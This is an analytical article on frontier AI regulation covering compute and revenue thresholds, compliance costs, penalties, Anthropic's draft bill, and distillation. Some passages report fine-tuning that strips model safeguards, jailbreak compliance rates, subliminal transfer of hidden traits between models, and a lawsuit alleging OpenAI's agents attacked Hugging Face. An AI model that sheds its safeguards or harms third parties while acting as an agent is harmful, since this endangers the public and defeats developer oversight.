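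Another method estimates a model's size by testing how many obscure facts it knows, since larger models tend to remember more. Bojie Li of Pine AI calibrated such a test on 89 models with published weights, according to the AI analyst Alan D. Thompson. The test suggests that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion. *Models Table* lists it at 3 trillion, just below that range. Even an exact total would not be enough to calculate GPT-5.5's training compute, which depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens.

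Regulators can demand figures that researchers can't, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators have no independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

### New York's public list

New York will soon provide the first official evidence of which companies consider themselves covered by its law. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The state's new AI oversight office must publish a list of those that have filed. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and developers have until January 1, 2027 to register.

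A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fees it owes and other penalties under the act. That is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Attorney General Letitia James's new AI enforcement unit may give companies a stronger reason to file on time than the daily penalty does (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

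The list should settle some of the unclear entries in the table. If Amazon or Microsoft files, it presumably accepts that it has trained or begun training a frontier model. If Alibaba files, a Chinese developer will have accepted the heavy duties of an American state law. Privately held developers must also name in their statements anyone who owns at least 5% of the company, which could help show which companies are affiliates. The office must publish the list of developers, but it doesn't have to publish the ownership details.

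A company might be missing from New York's list because it has no frontier model, too little revenue or no activity in the state, or because it broke the law by not filing. Smaller frontier developers don't have to file, so a lab like Safe Superintelligence would not appear however large its model was. Cooley explains that accredited New York universities engaged in academic research are also exempt. The law doesn't require the list to include any model's training compute. The EU's list could be more informative because Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, not just the companies that make them.

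## What coverage costs and how it changes competition

What the companies on New York's list will pay for coverage depends heavily on how much of the required work they already do.

### What a covered developer pays for

Staff time is the most predictable expense, and most of it is a fixed cost. Employees have to draft the required documents and keep them up to date, and lawyers have to check them against rules that differ between the states and the EU.

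Evaluations can cost much more for a developer that starts from nothing, because it needs people who understand biological weapons and hacking, realistic test environments and enough computing power to run the model many times. Good security requires spending on equipment and guards, and it also slows research because fewer employees may handle a model's weights. Audit costs and government fees are easier to identify.

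The cost of delay, by contrast, grows with the product's revenue. A model that would bring in $300 million a year earns about $820,000 a day, so releasing it a month late costs about $25 million in revenue, although some customers will buy later. The state laws in force or about to take effect require a developer to publish its report by the time it releases the model, but not to wait for approval. They therefore cause delay mainly when the paperwork isn't ready or when a test reveals a problem that the developer's own framework requires it to fix.

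The same duties can cost two developers different amounts, as a hypothetical annual budget shows. Both developers follow European law and the state laws. One already runs a thorough safety program, and the other has never tested its models for severe risks or protected their weights well.

| Added cost per year | Developer with a safety program | Developer without one |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and legal work on documents | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
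| Evaluations | $0.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Security | $0.1 million | $2.8 million |
| Outside audit | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Government fees | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Total | $4.0 million | $10.0 million |

The developer with the program may spend far more than $10 million a year on safety, but only $4 million of that is due to the law.

The leading labs resemble this developer more than the other one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as labs with approaches similar to its own. This is partly because of which bills legislators passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, concludes that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the ones that became law mirror industry practice.

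A law can still make an existing practice more burdensome by making it harder to abandon. A company can quietly drop a voluntary test that has become inconvenient. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it risks a penalty if it ignores the old version in the meantime. Losing that freedom may be what a company minds most, even though the loss won't appear in any budget.

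### Published estimates

The best-known official cost estimate for the EU's AI Act covers a different part of the law, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that costs €170,000 to supply. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's cost.

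These figures build on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021). They used a standard cost model, which lists the tasks a rule creates, estimates how long each takes and multiplies the hours by a wage. They also estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

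These estimates are of little use for frontier models. The assessment could not include the separate duties for general-purpose models because legislators added them after the Commission's 2021 proposal. A larger training run doesn't need proportionally longer documents, so the assessment's upper percentage may not apply to a €50 million run, where it would give more than €4 million. The method also suits paperwork better than research, because nobody can say in advance how many hours it takes to find out whether a new model can help build a weapon.

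No comparably well-known estimate covers the frontier duties in California, New York or Illinois. The table's $10 million total is an assumption, and a particular company's cost could be several times higher or lower. The examples that follow depend less on the exact total than on most of the cost being fixed.

### Just below the line

A fixed cost of $10 million is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $50 million. For OpenAI, which had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025, it would be less than 0.1%. The states' revenue test exempts the $50 million company from the heavier duties, as intended. But because those duties all begin at $500 million, the test also gives a company just below that threshold a reason to stay there.

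Suppose the company keeps 40 cents of every additional dollar it earns. If its revenue rises from $500 million to $510 million, it gains $4 million but takes on $10 million in new costs, leaving it $6 million worse off. It needs $25 million in additional revenue to cover those costs, so any revenue between $500 million and $525 million leaves it worse off than stopping at the threshold.

The incentive to stay below the threshold hardly matters to a fast-growing AI company. If its revenue doubles every year, it passes from $500 million to $525 million in less than a month, and it would make no sense to stop growing to save $10 million. The incentive is stronger for a company whose sales have leveled off, and for any company that can stay below the threshold without giving up sales. For instance, a company on course for $503 million could start $4 million of contracts in January instead of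 December, which would delay the heavier duties for a year with almost no loss of revenue.

Staying below the compute threshold can be just as cheap. A developer that planned a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it to 9.9 × 10^25, a reduction of about 6%. Suppose the part of the model's prediction error that more training can remove falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.05, which is close to early published estimates. The error would then be higher by a factor of

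(1.05 / 0.99)^0.05 ≈ 1.003

or about 0.3%. Customers would be unlikely to notice. If the company earned more than $500 million a year and had never trained a frontier model, this small change would spare it every duty in the state laws, not just the heavier ones.

A developer that needs a much larger model to compete has no incentive to stay below the threshold, because it can't shrink a run of 5 × 10^26 operations enough to do so. The incentive is also weaker for companies that have already crossed the threshold. The state definitions cover a developer that "has trained" a frontier model, so a smaller next model doesn't end its status. In Europe, the presumption applies to each model separately, so a company can decide again with every release whether to stay below the threshold.

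### How firms behave at other size thresholds

Too few frontier developers exist to show statistically whether companies deliberately stay below these thresholds. Economists have studied two other size-based rules that apply to many more firms.

In France, many labor laws, including the requirement to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. From the shape of that cluster, they estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. They estimated the resulting loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 0.9% if wages could fall freely.

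Some firms in the cluster may have more employees than they report. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* that under-reporting explains much of the pattern. If so, the French rules distorted hiring less than the cluster suggests, and employers broke them more often.

This second finding probably applies better to AI than the first. A French firm can stay at 49 employees and remain viable for decades, but an AI developer that stops growing while competing for customers may not last long. The loss of GDP doesn't apply to AI at all, because it came from thousands of firms staying too small. But French employers found it easy to misstate a number they reported themselves, and AI developers also report their own compute, which regulators can rarely check.

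The American example involves audits, so it is closer to the Illinois law. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and it requires larger ones to have an auditor confirm the assessment. Companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million could put off compliance. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) compared companies on either side of that threshold and found that compliance roughly doubled small companies' audit fees and, on balance, lowered their market value. Compliance also made their reported earnings more conservative, as Congress had intended.

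Some companies worked to stay below $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* that companies with a reason to remain exempt invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. These companies also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings than comparable companies, which helps keep a share price down.

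The comparison suggests that audits required by AI laws can be expensive for the smallest covered companies, and that managers will keep their companies under a dollar threshold when doing so costs little. It is weaker evidence of how many AI developers would do this. Paying a dividend to shrink the public float costs a company's owners little, since they receive the money, whereas a developer that turns away $25 million in sales loses that money to a competitor.

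In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from the auditor's confirmation, even if their float was above $75 million. California's legislature reasoned similarly when it added a revenue test to SB 53.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published in June, made the cost of coverage a national argument in late 2026. It recommends federal duties that go beyond the state laws (Anthropic, 2026). Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and, within six months of the law's enactment, start hiring an independent evaluator to review it. A government agency would have some power to block or deter dangerous releases.

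Anthropic would apply these duties only to developers of models that require more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. These developers would also have to earn more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats both conditions.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, eliminating competition from start-ups and open-source models.

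On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks responded the next day that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal legislation, Sacks argued that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that rich labs can absorb compliance costs that smaller developers can't (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

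Sacks's objection holds for a compute threshold alone but largely fails if the bill also includes the revenue and spending conditions. Many start-ups could raise the estimated $7 million that 10^25 FLOP cost in 2024, and the price keeps falling. Sacks is also right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's budget. But under Anthropic's framework, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties, however large its model was. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on research and development, a compliance cost of $10 million would add 1% to that spending.

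The leaked draft probably keeps those conditions. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. Cimino cautioned that the draft leaves out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law, but he was referring to ideas too new to put into a bill, and the revenue and spending conditions are not new. If the draft left out those conditions, Sacks's warning about start-ups would be largely correct.

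Cimino's reply focused on other criticisms, including how far the bill would override state law and how difficult it would make it to block a model. He also discussed "risk thresholds", but these are the levels of harm, such as $1 billion in damage, that a risk must reach before the law applies to it. Anthropic's best answer to Sacks is therefore still the pair of financial conditions it published in June.

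Those conditions would treat some start-ups more leniently than current state law does. The hypothetical start-up in the earlier four-firm comparison has the lighter duties in all three states. It would have none under Anthropic's framework, which has only one tier, because its revenue is $300 million and its AI spending averages about $670 million a year. The draft would also override the main state laws on frontier AI. A better criticism of the proposal than Sacks's is that, if it keeps the framework's conditions, the start-up could stop reporting safety incidents altogether.

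The charge that the proposal would suit Anthropic still has some merit. Among covered companies, those with established safety programs would have less new work to do. In the hypothetical budget, that advantage is worth $6 million a year, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and a much smaller share for a competitor such as Google. The framework would be a poor way to eliminate the start-ups Anthropic is accused of targeting, because Anthropic's conditions exempt most of them. But Sacks's word "eventually" is partly justified, because the $500 million threshold would rise with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry. An ordinary software company could one day earn that much from AI features and train a model above 10^25 FLOP.

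Safety advocates also attacked the draft, but for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would license them. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would give the department's judgment no special weight. Hashim does think the draft has good rules on security and on models that escape their developers' control.

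The rule on evaluators affects competition as well as safety. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding review at the lowest price. That competition would make coverage cheaper for everyone, including the smaller developers Sacks is concerned about. But a lab that paid for a demanding review would again have higher costs than its rivals, which is the problem a mandate is supposed to solve.

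### When a mandate equalizes costs

A mandate puts competitors on equal terms only if it covers every company whose product customers would accept as a substitute. An online service can take on new customers quickly, so even one good exempt model could limit what the covered companies can charge.

The effect on competition depends on whether the cost is fixed or rises with use. A developer that spends $10 million on documents has no reason to charge more for each use of its model, because another use adds nothing to the $10 million. The expense reduces its profit and might lead a small company to leave the market, but it doesn't help an exempt rival undercut its price. A safeguard that runs with every answer, such as a second model that screens for dangerous requests, raises the cost of each use. If it adds 5%, an exempt rival with the same technology can charge about 5% less indefinitely.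 State laws impose mostly fixed costs, while the European duty to mitigate systemic risk can raise the cost of each use.

The duties also have to match in substance, and the state laws don't ensure this because each developer writes its own framework. Even if the duties are identical, fixed compliance costs are a greater burden on the company with less revenue.

In a mathematical model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a mandate on only some of the companies that make a product can even reduce safety. One company, the base developer, builds a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A regulator first announces the minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the base developer brings the AI model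 to safety level B, and the specialist raises it to the final level S.

In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to final safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes:

Base developer's profit = δrS − c₀B²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rS − c₁(S − B)²

Here, δ is the base developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Laufer and colleagues often set r, c₀ and c₁ to 1. If the two companies also split the revenue equally, then without regulation each adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and each earns 0.1875.

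Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of at least 0.49, slightly less than the companies already achieve, but holds only the specialist to it. Because the specialist must reach 0.49 even without help, the base developer can stop investing in safety and still collect half the revenue. This raises the base developer's profit from 0.1875 to 0.245. The specialist does all the safety investment itself and earns a profit of only about 0.005, just enough to stay in business. The requirement therefore lowers final safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

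A lower minimum of 0.40 does more damage, since the base developer still prefers to invest nothing and final safety falls to 0.40. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers final safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum does this whenever the companies share the revenue, however they divide it, and that the drop is larger when the base developer takes a bigger share.

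Regulating both companies can reverse the result. If the base developer must reach a safety level of at least 0.5 and the specialist at least 1, final safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, a third more than before. An informal promise wouldn't have achieved this, because once the base developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75, leaving the base developer with only 0.125. The law makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

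In another version of the model, one base developer and three specialists invest in performance as well as safety. A safety minimum for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. A minimum for the base developer alone made all three slightly safer. With minimums for both, no product was less safe than without regulation, and the least safe one improved further.

The state laws put most of their duties on base developers, so they resemble the case in which only the base developer has to meet a minimum, where safety rises a little. The backfiring result applies more directly to proposals that would regulate only the uses of AI, not the underlying models. The model behind that result assumes that customers pay for safety and that companies always obey the law. Customers may pay for a medical tool that makes fewer mistakes, but few will pay extra to reduce the risk that a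 stranger builds a weapon. The model also leaves out the case in which one base developer is above a threshold and a rival is below it. It supports the general point that an exemption changes the behavior of the companies around it, but it can't show whether a particular size threshold would reduce safety.

### Whether penalties are large enough

A company that ignores the law without consequence has the same advantage as an exempt company. The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of a company at the state threshold and with OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

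| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.008% |
| New York and Illinois | $3 million for a repeated violation | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million a day, here for 30 days | 6% | 0.2% |

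State penalties are small even compared with the cost of compliance. Suppose a developer saves $6 million a year by skipping evaluations and security work that its framework promises. A single California penalty of $1 million would leave it $5 million ahead. If it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the state would have to prove 25 violations before the expected penalty exceeded the savings. Under the European rule, a company with $13 billion in revenue could owe up to $390 million, so even a 2% chance of that fine would outweigh the $6 million in savings.

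In practice, the state laws probably deter more than this. A violation would embarrass a company that sells to banks and governments, and its lawyers would be reluctant to approve a deliberate one. Prosecutors may also be able to count each missing report or false statement separately. But in the United States, a developer that wants to save the $6 million can do so more safely by writing a framework that doesn't promise the work, and larger penalties would not remove that option.

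Federal proposals are moving toward heavier penalties. An earlier discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, also had penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A daily penalty makes it expensive to ignore an order for long, but the same fine takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small company's. Anthropic's framework would instead increase penalties with global revenue and repeated violations. That would deter large and small companies about equally and expose Anthropic to much larger fines than state law does.

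California's most prominent case so far may show how much the new laws matter compared with older ones. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The central allegation, that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, resembles a negligence claim more than a claim under SB 53, which mainly punishes developers for failing to publish or report what the law requires, or to follow their own frameworks. It is unclear from this allegation alone whether the state also relies on SB 53.

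California can bring a claim under SB 53 only against frontier developers. General laws on negligence or public nuisance have no compute threshold, so the state could bring a similar case under them against a developer of any size whose agents did the same damage. If it wins on those grounds, developers below the thresholds that have enough money to lose will also have a financial reason to pay for safeguards.

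## Distilled and fine-tuned models

A developer can sell a model close to the frontier while using little training compute of its own by building on another company's model. It can fine-tune that model directly, or it can use distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Whether the developer then has safety duties depends on how much of the other company's compute the law attributes to it.

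### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the technique its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their method, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Suppose a text begins "After the rain, the road was". Ordinary training data supplies one next word, perhaps "wet". A teacher might give 70% to "wet", 20% to "slippery" and 10% to "muddy", so the student learns from one example that all three make sense and how likely each is. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

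L = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here, p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, and q(w) is the student's. If the student starts with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the loss is about 1.00. It falls to its minimum, about 0.80, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

A company that pays for access to a rival's model usually gets only text, not all these probabilities. It therefore collects many questions and answers and trains the student to write similar answers. The student gets less information per word, but the text can include complete worked solutions to hard problems.

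Worked solutions from a teacher model save the student's developer a lot of compute because it doesn't have to find them by trial and error. Suppose the student solves a programming problem once in 500 attempts. In reinforcement learning, its developer must generate about 500 attempts to get one success. A teacher that solves the problem half the time needs about two. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the teacher uses about 40,000 tokens per success instead of 10 million.

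The student still needs its own pre-training. A student with 30 billion active parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The student's training compute is about a quarter of the European threshold and less than 3% of the American one. Training the teacher may have taken 10^27 FLOP, 370 times as much. At the 2024 price used earlier, the compute would cost about $1.9 million for the student and $700 million for the teacher.

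### How much ability and safety survive

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, into six smaller open models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The version based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1%, compared with 71.5% for R1. The same Qwen model scored only 47.0% on the mathematics competition when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to it instead of distilling R1.

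This second stage of training took very little compute. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the training would have used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba had used for pre-training. But a small student model gains much less. The smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the mathematics competition.

Distillation also works better for some abilities than others. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests found little improvement on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The student models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Later students are trained on much better material, including long chains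 of reasoning, so the 2023 result probably understates what distillation can do now. It is still a reason to doubt that a student that matches its teacher on a few popular benchmarks also matches it on every other task.

Distillation passes on safeguards less reliably than capabilities. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and a developer collecting useful answers has no reason to keep refusals. Distillation can also weaken safeguards that the student already had. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models on Alpaca, a harmless set of questions with answers from an OpenAI model. The share of dangerous requests that it answered harmfully rose from less than 1% to about 16%. They also removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning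 it on ten deliberately chosen examples, for less than $0.20.

The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a larger comparison in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The result doesn't show that distillation caused the difference, since DeepSeek may have spent less on safety training.

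A student model can pick up traits from its teacher that don't appear in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second copy of the original model named owls as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A company that distills its own model might therefore pass on some good or bad tendencies by accident, but a rival that starts from a different model probably wouldn't pick up the teacher's cautious behavior this way.

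### The accusations of 2026

For much of 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

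The White House made a similar accusation in April. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes a memorandum from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He wrote that the copies can't match the full abilities of the originals but sell for less, and that distillation lets their makers remove safeguards. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar.

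On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

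For a November investigation, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

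The quantities help reconcile these views. If the 16 million exchanges with Claude averaged 3,000 tokens, they contained about 48 billion tokens. They couldn't have replaced pre-training, because that is only 0.3% of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example. But 16 million is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1, which is plenty for the later stages of training. The Chinese developers probably did most of their own pre-training and saved on research and reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, too few to explain much of that company's success.

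The thresholds do not depend on whether a developer obtained a teacher model's answers honestly. A company that distills a rival's model in breach of the rival's terms of use has the same training compute as a company that runs the same training on answers from its own model.

### What the laws count

The table shows what each law or bill counts when a developer trains a student from the beginning on a teacher's outputs.

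| Law or bill | Teacher's training | Generating the student's data | Student's own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Does not count | Counts if the data is private | Counts |
| California and New York | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Counts |
| RAISE before its amendment | Could make the student a frontier model | Did not count toward the cost minimum | Its final run counted toward the cost minimum |

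In Europe, the compute used to generate training data could matter for a student model that relies heavily on its teacher. A teacher with 1 trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^12 operations to write each token. If it writes 1 trillion of the student's 15 trillion training tokens, the student's total rises from 2.7 × 10^24 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student would pass the 10^25 threshold only if the teacher wrote about 3.7 trillion tokens, a quarter of the training data. A developer that secretly collected 10 billion tokens from a rival's model of the same size would add 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the student's total. The developer would have to guess this figure, since companies rarely disclose how many active parameters their models have.

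California's definition covers the "original training run" and later changes to a "preceding foundation model". A student model that starts with random weights has its own original run, and the teacher is not an earlier version of it, so the teacher's training doesn't seem to count. The wording in New York and in the U.S. House bill leads to the same result.

The rules are less clear when a developer makes a student by cutting parts out of the teacher and then using distillation to repair the damage. The European Commission tells developers to count the compute behind any existing weights they build into a model, but it excludes the compute used to train a teacher used for distillation. The first rule seems to fit better, because the student keeps some of the teacher's weights as well as learning from its answers. If so, a student cut from a teacher trained with 10^27 operations would be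 far above the European threshold, however small the student was.

One good reason not to count the teacher's training compute in every case is that students of the same teacher can differ greatly, as DeepSeek's results show. If a law attributed all of a 10^27-operation teacher's compute to its students, a tiny model that summarizes messages on a phone would be above every compute threshold, as would a student that nearly matched its teacher. A student's developer would also need to know how much compute was used to train someone else's model, and that figure may be secret.

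Leaving out the teacher model's training compute entirely makes the student's compute total a poor guide to where its abilities came from. The thresholds are based on a relationship between compute and capability that mostly concerns models trained on ordinary data. A student's developer benefits from a much larger training run that doesn't count toward the threshold. In Europe, the Commission could still designate a very capable student as a systemic-risk model, but the American states have no such procedure.

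### New York's deleted clause

New York tried to cover distilled models. The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), which Governor Hochul signed that December, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million. There was no minimum number of operations for distilled models.

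An earlier version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, had no cost minimum in this clause. Instead, the definition of a large developer required a company to have trained at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million. A company that met the definition would have had duties even for a distilled model that cost $50,000. Legislators then exempted such cheap models by moving the $5 million figure into the distillation clause.

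The clause would have covered fewer models than its wording suggests. At the 2024 price, $5 million paid for about 7 × 10^24 operations. The student in the earlier example cost $1.9 million to train on 15 trillion tokens, so it would have been exempt unless its developer had used about 40 trillion. Like SB 1047's cost test, the clause would have exempted larger students as computing got cheaper. The cost included only the final training run, not what a developer paid for a teacher's answers.

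The definition of distillation left other gaps. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. A developer that used a frontier model to grade its student's attempts during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have "similar or equivalent capabilities". The teacher had to be a frontier model of the first kind, so the clause did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model.

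The RAISE Act's duties fell only on a developer that had both met the $5 million minimum and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the $5 million minimum among the criteria for being a large developer, which could be misread to mean that spending $5 million on distillation was enough. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. Even if V3 had met the rest of the definition, DeepSeek would have needed about 18 such models to reach $100 million.

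The clause would therefore have added few duties for the efficient rivals that covered developers worry about. It would mostly have affected large American companies that make cheaper versions of their own best models. Those companies would have needed a safety protocol for each distilled model above $5 million and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York dropped the distillation clause when it rewrote the law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed in March 2026, repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that doesn't mention distillation. The new act's opening findings don't explain the change. In the memorandum that accompanied her earlier signature, as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes it, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".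 That could apply to the distillation clause, but also to much of the rest of the bill. The most likely explanation is that New York copied California's definition of a frontier model, which had never included distilled models.

Under the amended law, a large frontier developer doesn't need a risk framework or a model report for a distilled model below 10^26 operations, even if the model is nearly as capable as its teacher and has many more users. Deleting the clause makes little difference to competition between that developer and a company like DeepSeek, which the clause probably wouldn't have covered anyway.

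### Who counts as the developer of a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning poses a different problem because the new model contains the old one's weights. Legislators have to decide how much someone must change a model before becoming responsible for the result.

Under SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. At the 2024 price, that many operations cost about $21 million, so any company that met the compute minimum would also have met the spending minimum. Once the price had fallen by more than half, a company would have needed more operations than that to spend $10 million.

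Below those minimums, SB 1047 treated the modified model as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Every fine-tuned version of a covered model therefore had a developer responsible for it. Critics argued that holding the original developer responsible was unfair to companies that publish their weights, because those companies can't control what other people do with the models.

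SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuning. The original training run counts toward the model's total, but a company is a frontier developer only if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that someone else trained with 10^27 therefore appears to have no duties, although the model's total is 1.08 × 10^27.

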